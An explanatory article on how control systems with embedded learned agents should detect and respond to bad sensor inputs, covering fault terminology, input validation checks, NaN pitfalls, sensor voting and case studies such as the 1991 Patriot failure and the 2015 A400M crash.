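# How embedded AI agents should fail when given invalid or contradictory inputs in control systems

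## Control loops, bad inputs and the ways a system can fail

An embedded AI agent is a learned component, usually a neural network, whose outputs act on a physical system such as a ship, an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant, either directly or through other software. Its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. The agent works from sensor readings, stored data and commands, and some of these will be wrong, as when a sensor ices over, an operator leaves a database field blank or two instruments disagree. Engineers have to decide beforehand whether the agent and the machinery around it should then stop, switch to a safe condition or carry on. Computer engineers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

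### The control loop

A control system repeats a short cycle, often many times a second. Sensors measure the physical system, an estimator infers the system's condition from the measurements, a controller picks a command, and actuators (motors, valves, control surfaces) carry it out.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the cycle in symbols. At step k the vehicle has a true state xₖ, such as its position and speed. The sensors deliver an observation yₖ = h(xₖ). A policy π maps the information gathered so far, Iₖ, to a control input uₖ = π(Iₖ), and physics produces the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ). The policy has no direct access to xₖ, only to what the sensors report through h. A sensor fault changes h but can leave f unchanged, so the vehicle can obey the same physics as before while the controller acts on distorted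 observations.

An invented aircraft will make this concrete. It is a small unmanned fixed-wing machine that cruises at 30 metres per second and stalls below 18, meaning that the wings no longer produce enough lift. It carries two airspeed probes, A and B. A learned agent could sit in any of three places on it:

- as perception, estimating airspeed from the probes, the engine power and a camera;
- as controller, turning that estimate into throttle and elevator movements;
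- as supervisor, choosing the next waypoint and target speed while a conventional autopilot does the flying.

One network can also span the whole path from sensor to actuator. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) treat this single-channel design as the simplest. They think it is unlikely to be acceptable where safety requirements are more than minimal, because every safety requirement placed on the function then applies to the network.

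The position matters for what a bad input does. A wrong number that enters a perception network comes out as a perfectly well-formed airspeed estimate, and nothing downstream marks it as suspect. A wrong number that enters the supervisor may send the aircraft to the wrong field, but the autopilot underneath can still keep it from stalling. (Zheng and colleagues use "supervisor" for something else, a filter between the controller and the actuators that can alter unsafe commands. That arrangement belongs to run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller.)

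### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday English treats as near-synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely shared set of definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never lead to failures because a later value overwrites them or nothing uses the corrupted part of the state.

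The chain continues from one component to the next. Suppose ice seals probe A while the aircraft flies level at 30 metres per second, and the estimator relies mainly on A. The operator asks for 25 metres per second. The controller reduces the throttle and the true speed falls, but the trapped pressure holds the reading at 30, so the controller reduces the throttle again. The probe failed when it first sent a wrong speed, and that failure was an external fault for the estimator. When the estimator used the reading, its state became wrong, and it passed the wrong speed on to the controller. If nothing interrupts the sequence, the aircraft stalls, which is the last failure in the chain.

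According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to do harm. On the aircraft, the vulnerability is an estimator that uses one probe's reading without comparing it with the other's, so ice on the probe is at most half the explanation for the stall.

Civil aviation uses the same words differently. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety, defines an "error" as a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers, which is closer to what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault.

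### Kinds of bad input

Bad inputs differ mainly in what it would take to notice them.

| Kind of input | Meaning | On the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | Breaks the format or meaning its receiver assumes | Probe A's message has letters in the speed field |
| Out of range | Well formed, but outside the limits set for it | Probe A reads 400 metres per second |
| Missing or stale | Absent, or too old to use | Probe A's latest reading is four seconds old |
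| Conflicting | Cannot be true together with another input | Probe A reads 30 and probe B reads 21 |
| Plausible but false | Wrong, but passes every check applied to it | Ice holds both probes at 30 while the true speed is 20 |

Commands can conflict with each other, just as readings can. An order to climb steeply and an order to hold 30 metres per second may together require more power than the engine has.

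A system can detect the malformed and out-of-range messages in the table from the messages themselves. It needs a clock to detect stale input and a second source to detect a conflict. A plausible but false input is one that passes all the system's existing checks, so a new check can move an input out of that row. If ice seals only probe A, a system that compares the probes detects a conflict, while a system that reads only A receives a plausible but false input. If ice seals both probes, comparing them doesn't reveal the fault, because the same cause has affected two supposedly independent instruments.

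Aviation analysts can already sort bad data with the guidewords for software hazards that Fenn and colleagues describe: omission, commission (a message nobody called for), early, late, and value. Missing data fall under omission and stale data under late, but every other row of the table falls under value, a coarse category for a component whose job is to interpret values. Fenn and colleagues suggest that AI components may need further guidewords.

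Learned components add a category that overlaps with those in the table. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained, though it may still be correct. If the aircraft dives and both probes correctly read 41 metres per second, which is within limits, that reading is out of distribution for a controller whose training flights never exceeded 35.

### Four ways of failing

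The terms "fail-stop" and "fail-silent" describe failing in a controlled way and come from 1980s research on computers that had to keep working after a processor broke. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) bases its method on a processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible outside it. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) lists three properties that such a processor needs: it halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage remains readable after the failure so that another processor can take over the task. Halting alone would not be enough in a system with deadlines, because the halted processor's work would remain undone.

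Schneider acknowledged that real processors have none of these properties, and that no finite amount of hardware can guarantee them, since enough simultaneous failures would also disable the error detection. His approximation, which tolerates up to k failures, runs the same program on k + 1 processors and keeps 2k + 1 copies of the stored data. Each time the program writes to storage, the storage processes compare the requests and halt the program if the requests differ. Making one logical computer stop reliably after a single failure (k = 1) therefore takes two copies of the program and three of the data.

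A related idea is the "fail-silent" node, which *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems* (Powell, 1991) defines as one that either functions according to its specification or stops functioning. Avižienis and colleagues credit the term to a 1988 paper from Delta-4, a European project that ran from 1986 to 1991 according to Navigators' *Delta-4*, a page by one of the research groups involved. According to Powell, to survive K failures a system needs K + 1 replicas of a software component if the nodes are fail-silent, and 3K + 1 if their failures are uncontrolled. Fail-silent nodes need fewer replicas because they transmit only correct results, so any result that arrives is usable. An uncontrolled node may send different wrong answers to different receivers, and the healthy replicas have to outvote it.

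NASA was already specifying "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" systems in its plans for the Space Shuttle around 1970. These terms and "fail-degraded" still have no single agreed meaning. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed their use in the automotive literature and found overlapping and contradictory meanings, along with many papers that don't define them at all. It bases its own definitions on the safe state, in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". For a given combination of faults, it sets a variable o to 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. It then compares the performance still available, p, with the performance expected of a fault-free system, written here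 as p₀.

| Term | What happens after a fault | Condition in the taxonomy | On the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-silent | The component detects the fault and stops producing output | Not used | Probe A detects that its heater has died and stops transmitting |
| Fail-safe | On detecting the fault, the system moves to a safe state, giving up its task if it must | o = 0 | The aircraft abandons its survey and lands |
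| Fail-degraded | The system keeps performing a reduced version of its function | o = 1 and p < p₀ | The survey continues with gentler turns and a wider margin above the stall |
| Fail-operational | The system keeps performing its function in full | o = 1 and p ≥ p₀ | Probe B takes over and the survey continues unchanged |

A system is fail-unsafe when o = −1. Stolte and colleagues leave out the term "fail-silent", partly because other writers don't clearly distinguish it from "fail-safe" and partly because silence is itself a signal to the receiver, as when a stream of readings suddenly stops. The term is still useful for a single component, which is how Powell used it.

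In this scheme, a label applies to a system only for a particular combination of faults. The aircraft may be fail-operational for ice on one probe and fail-unsafe for ice on both. To call the whole aircraft fail-operational, its designers would have to know every possible combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

Other sources define these terms differently, sometimes very differently. Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time systems whom Stolte and colleagues quote, counts a system as fail-operational if it keeps up a minimal level of service, which the table would call fail-degraded. Several automotive writers use fail-operational for a system that keeps going only until it has reached a safe state. The FAA's "fail-safe design concept" is broader still. It requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and its listed techniques include redundancy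 that lets a function continue. The Space Shuttle's avionics had to be "fail operational/fail safe". *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* explains that they had to be capable of the full mission after any one failure and of a safe return to a runway after any two. "Fail safe" therefore meant that the Shuttle could keep flying, and because re-entry and landing demanded as much of the onboard systems as any other phase, a weaker backup would not have been useful.

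### Safe for the part, dangerous for the whole

Kopetz also points out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. Stolte and colleagues apply this to a car with electronic steering, in which two motors push the same steering rack. Motor A develops a fault and stops exerting torque, which is fail-safe behaviour for that motor. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but enough to drive safely. If B can't supply enough to drive safely, the definitions imply that the steering is fail-unsafe, although motor A failed as its designers intended.

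The invented aircraft has the same problem. Probe A detects that its heater has failed and stops sending readings, so it reports no false speed. But suppose the software between the probe and a learned controller fills the empty field with a zero. The controller was trained only on flights with two working probes, so it may respond as if the aircraft had lost its speed and push the nose down. At 500 metres the aircraft would lose some height, but at 20 metres, on the approach to landing, it would hit the ground.

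Or suppose that the flight computer shuts itself down whenever the probes disagree. That is sensible on the runway, but in the air it leaves nothing to move the control surfaces. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight can't reach a safe state by doing nothing; it has to fly to one. Similarly, Sakharov (2026) argues in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that safety at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, depends on whether both the combination of all the variables and the path from one configuration to the next are admissible.

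### What conventional software can show about learned agents

The military system failures most relevant to this subject, such as the cruiser USS Yorktown's loss of propulsion in 1997, involved conventional software that programmers wrote by hand, with no machine-learned components.

Such cases are good evidence about an agent's surroundings. They can show how an unchecked value enters a system, how one component's failure causes a fault in the next, and what the crew can still use afterwards. All of this depends on interfaces, networks and procedures that a learned agent installed in the same place would inherit.

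They say much less about what the agent itself would do with the bad value. Conventional code that divides by zero will often raise an exception, which the program handles or which stops it. A typical neural network multiplies and adds, so it will turn almost any finite numbers of the right count into an output without crashing. Ordinary programs can also carry on wrongly, though. In *How fail-stop are faulty programs?*, Chandra and Chen (1998) pointed out that most fault-tolerant designs try to stop a faulty program before it writes permanent data or communicates with other processes, and that there was little experimental evidence on whether program failures follow that pattern.

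Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining how often a machine-learning component will fail in ways that matter for safety. They also expect such a component to be worse than traditional software at detecting its own erroneous behaviour, which is a problem for any design that relies on the agent to notice a fault and hand over control.

Stolte and colleagues' definitions assume that the system's specification is sufficient and that its designers have fully considered the technology's limitations. Those assumptions may not hold for a learned estimator, which can misjudge airspeed in unfamiliar weather even when nothing in it is broken. A response triggered by detecting a fault may then never start. The car industry covers such shortcomings under a separate standard from the one for malfunctions. Zheng and colleagues find the same divide in current research on autonomous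 vehicles. Engineers mostly handle internal faults with fail-safe mechanisms that act once the system has observed or reliably inferred the fault. Methods for handling physical hazards typically come with formal guarantees, whereas the field still relies heavily on empirical testing for out-of-distribution inputs.

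## Checking a value before the agent uses it

Software usually sits between a sensor and an embedded agent, where it tests each message and then either passes the value on or handles it differently. The tests run roughly from simple to demanding, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, the software can't meaningfully check a speed against a limit of 60 until it has confirmed that the field holds a number and identified the number's unit.

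### Six checks, in order

A format and type check confirms that the message has the expected length and fields, and that the speed field holds a number. It rejects the message from probe A, which has letters where the speed should be. It can't detect an incorrect number, and it accepts a zero even if a later program will divide by it, as happened with a zero entered aboard USS Yorktown.

A range check can miss a value sent in the wrong unit. Suppose a mechanic fits the invented aircraft with a probe that reports knots, while the controller expects metres per second. At 18 metres per second, where the aircraft stalls, the probe sends 35, which the controller reads as well above the stall speed. At cruise it sends 58, still under a limit of 60. The sender has to state the unit in the message or the interface definition, and the receiver has to compare it with the unit it expects. This comparison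 won't catch data labelled with the wrong unit.

A range check with limits of 0 and 60 rejects a reading of 400 but accepts a false reading of 30 from an iced probe. Tighter limits, say 18 to 35, would catch more faults but would also reject a correct reading of 41 in a dive, when the controller most needs it.

A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the last one accepted. If the aircraft's speed can't change by more than 10 metres per second in one second, and readings arrive ten times a second, then any step larger than 1 metre per second is suspect. The check misses slow drift and frozen readings, whose rate of change is zero. Because a working probe's output jitters a little, engineers can add a second test that treats a value that never moves as suspect.

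This check can also reject correct readings. When the ice breaks off probe A, its output drops from 30 to the true value of 20 in one step. If the software always allows a step of 1 from the last accepted value, it will reject every reading near 20 from then on. If the permitted step grows with the time since that value, the software will accept the probe's readings again after one second.

An age check needs the time the sensor took the measurement, not the time the agent received it. The maximum acceptable age depends on how fast the quantity can change. The aircraft cruises 12 metres per second above its stall speed and could lose that margin in 1.2 seconds in the worst case, so a four-second-old airspeed is useless, while a four-second-old air temperature is fine. The check fails if a relay resends an old value with a new timestamp, or if the sensor's and agent's clocks disagree.

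The last check is against the system's current mode. An airspeed of zero is correct on a parked aircraft and impossible in level flight. An order to retract the landing gear makes sense only in the air. But the software infers the mode from other inputs, such as a switch on the wheels, and if that switch sticks at "on the ground", a zero airspeed at 500 metres passes. (Comparing the two probes would catch more, at the price of having to decide which one to believe.)

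### After a rejection

Rejecting a value doesn't delay the controller's next cycle, which starts a tenth of a second later, so the value has to be replaced by then. There are four common ways to do this.

| Response | Where it works | Danger on the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Dropouts of a few cycles | A reading held at 30 while the true speed falls does the same harm as ice |
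| Substitute a default | Quantities with a harmless neutral value | A default of 0 looks like a stall, and a default of 30 looks like normal cruise |
| Mark the value as invalid | Receivers that read the mark and have another way to fly | A controller that reads only the number ignores the mark |
| Refuse the command | Situations where carrying on as before is safe | After a garbled order to climb, the aircraft flies on level towards a hill |

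An agent that holds the last accepted value needs a time limit, which for this airspeed would be about a second. If it refuses a command, it needs to tell the operator, who will otherwise assume that the aircraft is climbing. A long run of rejections should also raise an alarm, since the value the software is checking against may be the one that is wrong.

### How "not a number" gets past a limit

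IEEE 754, the standard for arithmetic on fractional numbers, defines a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as zero divided by zero. The rate-of-change check can produce a NaN by itself. If a message arrives twice with the same speed and timestamp, the change in speed and the elapsed time are both 0, so the rate is 0/0.

Most arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so the problem at least stays visible. Comparisons are different. Allred, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FlowFPX*, a toolkit for tracing these values, describe operations such as "less than" as killing a NaN, because the answer is an ordinary true or false with no trace of the bad value. Here is a limit written in the natural way:

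```
if speed > 60:
    reject
else:
    accept
```

Every greater-than or less-than comparison with a NaN is false. "NaN > 60" is therefore false, and the code accepts the value. A second test for "speed < 0" doesn't help, because that is false as well. The cure is to state what is acceptable and reject everything else:

```
if speed >= 0 and speed <= 60:
    accept
else:
    reject
```

For ordinary numbers, this check does the same as the first version with the "speed < 0" test added. A NaN fails both comparisons, so the check rejects it.

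Allred and colleagues give an example in which the damage is harder to spot because the wrong result looks like a normal number. A short routine that searches the list 1, 5, NaN, 4 for the largest number returns 4, because the NaN replaces the 5 and the 4 then replaces the NaN. They also injected NaNs into a widely used equation solver. The solver detected one and printed a message that it would exit, but then looped forever because the NaN made the condition of an inner loop permanently false.

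In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace series started its run and drove straight into a concrete wall. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes an engineer from the team, who explained that something had turned the steering signal into a NaN during an earlier lap with a human at the wheel, and the steering locked fully to the right. The team's data validation covered only valid numbers. The monitors showed the NaN among about 1,500 other values, but the operators normally watched the indicator flags, which were all green.

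### Clipping and normalising

Software that prepares data for a neural network usually clips values to a permitted range and rescales them, and both steps can turn an invalid input into an ordinary one. For example, clipping turns the reading of 400 into 60, so the network receives a fast but permitted speed, with no sign that the probe has failed.

With a NaN the result can depend on how the programmer happened to write the clip. In Python these two lines agree for every ordinary number:

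```
max(0.0, min(60.0, speed))
min(60.0, max(0.0, speed))
```

If the speed is a NaN, the first returns 60, which the controller reads as an aircraft going very fast, and the second returns 0, which it reads as one that has stopped. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022), a paper on two widely used libraries for matrix arithmetic, traces part of the problem to the IEEE 754 standard. The 2008 version defined min and max operations that might or might not pass a NaN on. The 2019 version added definitions that always do, but Demmel and colleagues expected languages and compilers to take a while to adopt them.

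Replacing a missing reading with 0 after rescaling can hide the fact that it is missing. Suppose the training flights had a mean airspeed of 28 metres per second and a standard deviation of 4, and the software feeds the network (speed − 28)/4. If the software replaces a missing speed with 0 before rescaling, the network receives −7, a value far from anything in training. If it does so after rescaling, the network receives the same input as it would at the mean speed, so no test for unusual inputs will detect the problem from that value alone.

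A NaN that reaches the network intact usually spreads through the multiplications and additions to the output, where a check can catch it. In one deliberate exception, *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging* (2026) defines a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small window and ignores any NaNs there. The chip also matters, because graphics processors lack built-in exception handling for NaN and for infinity, the special value for results too large to store. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (2026) attributes 12.1% of the numerical bugs it collected to these two values.

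Checking only the two ends of the network is therefore not quite enough. In experiments on hardware faults, *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) monitored the output of every layer and counted any run containing a NaN or an infinity as a detected error. This method catches invalid numbers but misses the reading of 400 that became 60 before the first layer.

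### Dhahran, 1991: every reading in range

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. Another 97 people were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot air-defence system protecting the area did not fire. The main public account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

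The part of the Patriot's software that failed was an input check. After the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The software then processed only radar returns from a region around that point, called the range gate. If it found an object there, it confirmed the object as a Scud.

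The prediction needed the time in seconds, but the system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal. The computer's registers held 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value kept 23 binary digits after the point, and the rest follows from that:

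- 0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8, and cutting off the fraction leaves 838,860.
- The stored value is 838,860 / 2²³, or about 0.0999999046.
- Each tick therefore loses about 0.0000000954 seconds, roughly one part in a million.
- In 100 hours the clock ticks 3,600,000 times, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 is about 0.343 seconds.

With unrounded figures, the same calculation reproduces the time errors in GAO's table to four decimal places. The distances are another matter.

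| Hours running | Clock ticks | Time error (seconds) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift given by GAO (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 46 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 115 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 576 | 687 |

GAO puts a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which gives a shift of 576 metres after 100 hours. Its table has 687, which implies a round 2,000 metres per second. (The table also has a slip in the 100-hour row, where the computed time ends in .6667. The error listed beside it would require .6567.)

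The choice of speed doesn't affect the conclusion, because the limit came from observation. Israeli data showed the gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours, and Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. At 2.5% an hour, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, which at that rate would have shifted the gate by over 250%.

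Skeel noticed that this arithmetic doesn't fully explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slow by a third of a second, subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all of the error. For pulses one second apart, about a millionth of a second remains. But while adapting the 20-year-old code to fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and they didn't insert it in all of them. As a result, the software subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full 0.3433-second error in the answer.

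In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) uses GAO's report to identify two design faults: the poor conversion, and the use of time since start-up when a short relative time would have worked. He argues that correcting either fault would have been enough to prevent the failure. Skeel's account of the mechanism is more convincing because it explains why an error common to all the clock times did not cancel out.

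None of the six checks, applied to the individual readings, would have prevented this failure. The clock count was a valid whole number, the speed was plausible, and the radar returns were genuine. The software discarded those returns because its own prediction was wrong. The running time, however, was out of range. The designers had expected the Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one site, and an alarm on hours since start-up would have been simple to program.

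The Army had known that something was wrong since 11 February, when it received the Israeli data. It released corrected software on the 16th, and on the 21st it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the attack.

A learned tracker would have done no better. A network might not detect that an elapsed time was a third of a second too long, and if the range gate came before the network, the network would never have received the Scud's position.

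### Seville, 2015: a missing file

By contrast, the fault that brought down an Airbus A400M near Seville on 9 May 2015 was extremely easy to detect. The aircraft, a military transport with four propeller engines, was on a test flight before delivery to Turkey. Three engines stopped responding shortly after take-off, and four of the six crew died.

A separate computer runs each engine on the Airbus A400M. The computer cannot interpret its sensor readings of the engine's turning force without a file of "torque calibration parameters", according to the BBC's *Fatal A400M crash linked to data-wipe mistake*. According to extracts from a confidential Spanish military report cited in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017), a software installation had failed partway and wiped the data for three engines, and a later upload never restored it.

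There were at least two chances to find this on the ground. The installation tool could have compared the stored data with what should have been there. Each engine computer could also have checked for its file at power-on, which requires no flight data. The engine-makers had warned Airbus and the European regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could cause engine data to be lost, and that technicians might not be alerted before take-off. The investigators judged the response to that warning inadequate.

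The crew got no alert on the ground. The aircraft was designed to give the first warning at 400 feet, according to a safety document described in Reuters' *A400M probe focuses on impact of accidental data wipe*. Regulators had reviewed and approved this design the year before, reasoning that the failure was unlikely and that the installation procedure included extra checks.

By then the available responses were much worse. Hepher's sources said the three engines froze at high power. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust, and the engines dropped to idle and stayed there. Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in ‘flight idle’ on crashed A400M* (2015) quotes Airbus confirming that attempts to regain power failed. The designers meant this lock at idle to stop a single faulty engine from surging back up and doing more damage,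 but had not foreseen three engines in that condition at once.

If the missing file had been discovered on the runway, the result would have been a delayed flight. A check therefore has to run, and someone has to be told the result, while stopping is still an option. The same applies to a learned engine controller, which would also need calibrated inputs. It might be worse in that, if the surrounding software passed it raw torque signals or replaced the missing values with zeros, it would probably keep issuing power commands with no sign that anything was missing.

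### What a validity flag has to carry

Of the four responses, only marking a value as invalid preserves a record that something went wrong. The mark is usually a single bit, valid or invalid, which doesn't hold enough information for the cases above. At Dhahran, a bit attached to the clock reading would have stayed at "valid" for all 100 hours. In the racing car, green meant only that no check had failed, but no check had covered the value that mattered.

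A more useful flag would carry:

- a status that separates "checked and good" from "not checked", "held", "substituted" and "failed", with "not checked" as the starting state;
- the check that failed, since a stale reading and an impossible one call for different responses;
- the time of measurement;
- a bound on the error, which grows while a value is held;
- the origin of the value, so that others derived from the same bad source can be flagged too.

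Half a second after probe A drops out on the invented aircraft, the message might read "30 metres per second, held, 0.5 seconds old, error up to 5 metres per second". The true speed is then at least 25 metres per second, comfortably above the stall speed. At 1.2 seconds, the error bound reaches 12 metres per second, so the true speed could be as low as 18 and holding the value is no longer defensible.

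The flag has to stay with the value because later software can't always reconstruct it. Processors keep their own exception flags, but Demmel and colleagues point out that these don't show whether an input already contained a NaN. For example, adding 3 to an existing NaN gives a NaN and raises no exception. The tracing tool in *FlowFPX* solves this by linking each tracked NaN to the original one.

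A learned agent also needs training examples in which the flag marks a value as invalid. Suppose engineers add an input v, equal to 1 for a valid speed and 0 for an invalid one, but every training flight had working probes. A neuron that receives v computes w·v + b plus its other terms, where w is the weight on the flag and b is a constant. Since v was always 1, only the sum w + b affected the neuron during training, and the split between w and b depended on how training started and proceeded. The first time v drops to 0 in flight, the neuron's input shifts by −w, a change whose effect was never tested in training.

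So the training flights need to include dropouts, held values and substituted values, with the same encoding and delays as on the real aircraft, and the agent has to be scored on how it flies during them. Even then, it may not respond to the flag in a situation it hasn't met, so the flag should also go to conventional code outside the network, which can apply the 1.2-second limit whatever the network does.

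## Deciding which of several conflicting inputs to believe

Probes A and B on the invented aircraft can each pass every check applied to a single reading and still disagree, with A reading 30 metres per second and B reading 21. The controller needs one airspeed, so the software has to derive one from the two readings or conclude that it can't.

### Comparing, averaging and voting

Comparing two probes requires only a subtraction and a tolerance. If a working probe can be off by 1 metre per second in either direction, two working probes can differ by at most 2, so the gap of 9 here proves that at least one is faulty. It doesn't show which one, because the readings would be the same whether A was wrong and the true speed was 21, or B was wrong and the true speed was 30.

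The average, 25.5, is wrong whichever reading is correct. Using the lower reading protects against a stall, but if the true speed is 30, the controller will keep adding unneeded power and the aircraft may exceed its maximum speed.

A third probe, C, resolves the conflict by reading 20.6. There are two common ways to use the third reading. A majority vote discards any reading that is too far from most of the others and averages the rest, which gives 20.8. Mid-value selection sorts the three readings and takes the middle one, 21. With three probes and one fault, the middle value always lies between the two healthy readings or equals one of them. If A jumped from 30 to 400, the middle value would still be 21, while the plain average would go from 23.9 to 147. Mid-value selection needs no tolerance, but it doesn't identify the bad probe, so the software may not detect that a second fault could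 now corrupt the result. If B then also ices up at 30, the middle value becomes 30.

*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) works out exactly which sensor errors a voter can detect. It presents a voter for avionics, verified with the proof checker Rocq to meet its requirements. Suppose a healthy sensor can be off by at most δ, here 1 metre per second, and three probes read 21, 21 and 23. The true speed could be 22, with all three healthy, or 20, with the last probe off by 3. Comparing the readings can't distinguish these cases, so an error of up to 3δ can go undetected. With enough healthy sensors, the voter detects every larger error.

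If up to f sensors may be wrong without reporting it, a majority vote needs 2f + 1 sensors. With four sensors and two faults, two can read 21 while the other two read 30, and the controller can't tell which pair is right, just as it can't when two probes disagree. Fewer sensors are needed if they report their own faults. If one of the two faulty sensors reports its fault, at most one hidden fault remains among the other three, and the two healthy sensors outvote it.

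The voter by AP and colleagues keeps using the same sensor where it can, because frequent switching makes the output less stable, a problem that also arises in the case of the F-35A fighter lost in Utah in 2022. If that sensor malfunctions briefly, the voter repeats its last output and reports how many cycles old that output is. If the voter cannot determine which sensors are healthy, it marks the output "unidentifiable" and holds it for a limited time in case the problem clears. The voter permanently excludes any sensor that malfunctions for a set number of consecutive cycles.

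If the system rejects a sensor only after a set number of consecutive bad readings, one reading that looks good resets the count to zero, so a sensor that keeps failing and recovering may never reach the limit. Engineers can instead use a counter that rises quickly with each bad reading and falls slowly with each good one, but this risks discarding a sensor that gave bad readings for only a few minutes.

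### When receivers get different values

So far, one voter has received all the readings. Suppose instead that the aircraft has several flight computers, which must agree on an airspeed or they may move the controls against each other. A worn connector can leave a signal's voltage on the border between 0 and 1, so one computer reads 30 and another reads 21 from the same message. This is a Byzantine fault, the kind named in the title of Schneider's 1984 paper.

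The computers could exchange what they received, but with one transmitter and two computers, P and Q, that isn't enough:

- If the transmitter is faulty, it sends 30 to P and 21 to Q, and Q correctly forwards 21 to P.
- If Q is faulty, the transmitter sends 30 to both, and Q wrongly forwards 21 to P.

In both cases, P receives 30 from the transmitter and 21 from Q. P should use 30 when Q is faulty, so it also has to use 30 when the transmitter is faulty, because it can't tell the two cases apart. By the same argument, Q has to use the 21 it received. The two healthy computers therefore end up with different airspeeds when the transmitter is faulty.

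A third computer, R, solves this. Each computer now holds three values, one from the transmitter and two forwarded by the other computers, and uses the middle value. If only the transmitter is faulty, all three computers hold the same three values and make the same choice. If only R is faulty, P and Q each hold two correct values, so the middle value is correct whatever R sends.

Surviving one fault therefore takes four units. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that surviving f such faults takes 3f + 1 units, the same number that Powell gives for replicas whose failures are uncontrolled. Signatures that a faulty computer can't forge reduce the number, because P could then check what the transmitter sent to Q. AP and colleagues exclude Byzantine faults from their model, which is why 2f + 1 sensors are enough for their voter.

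### Testing a reading against a prediction

A prediction can break a tie between two probes without a third one. The software estimates what the airspeed should be from other information, such as engine power and the angle of the nose, and subtracts the estimate from the reading. The difference is the residual. Dividing it by its expected noise gives a score:

z = (measured − predicted) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual when nothing is wrong, so it has to include the errors of both the probe and the prediction. If these errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 metres per second, σ is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 metre per second. Suppose the prediction is 22 metres per second, probe A scores 8 and probe B scores −1. Probe A is then almost certainly the faulty one.

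The common "three-sigma" test rejects any reading with a score above 3 or below -3. If the noise is normally distributed, a healthy probe fails this test on 0.27% of its readings. At 50 readings a second, that is one false alarm every 7.4 seconds on average.

Requiring three failures in a row makes false alarms much rarer. If the noise in each reading is independent of the last, the chance that three given readings all fail is 0.0027³, or about 2 in 100 million, and a false alarm occurs about once every 12 days. However, real faults take longer to detect, especially small ones. The table shows the average wait for an alarm after a constant error appears.

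| Error in the reading | One failure raises the alarm | Three in a row raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 7.4 seconds | 11.8 days |
| 1σ | 0.9 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 2σ | 0.13 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| 4σ | 0.02 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

For the gross error on probe A, the delay is negligible. An error of 2σ takes almost fifty times longer to catch.

The estimate of one false alarm in 12 days assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, which is optimistic. A gust that lasts a second affects 50 readings together, so three failures in a row may be one event counted three times, and false alarms will be far more frequent. Testing only one reading per second would restore some independence, but three failures would then take at least two seconds to accumulate, and in the worst case the aircraft can slow from cruise to its stall speed in 1.2 seconds.

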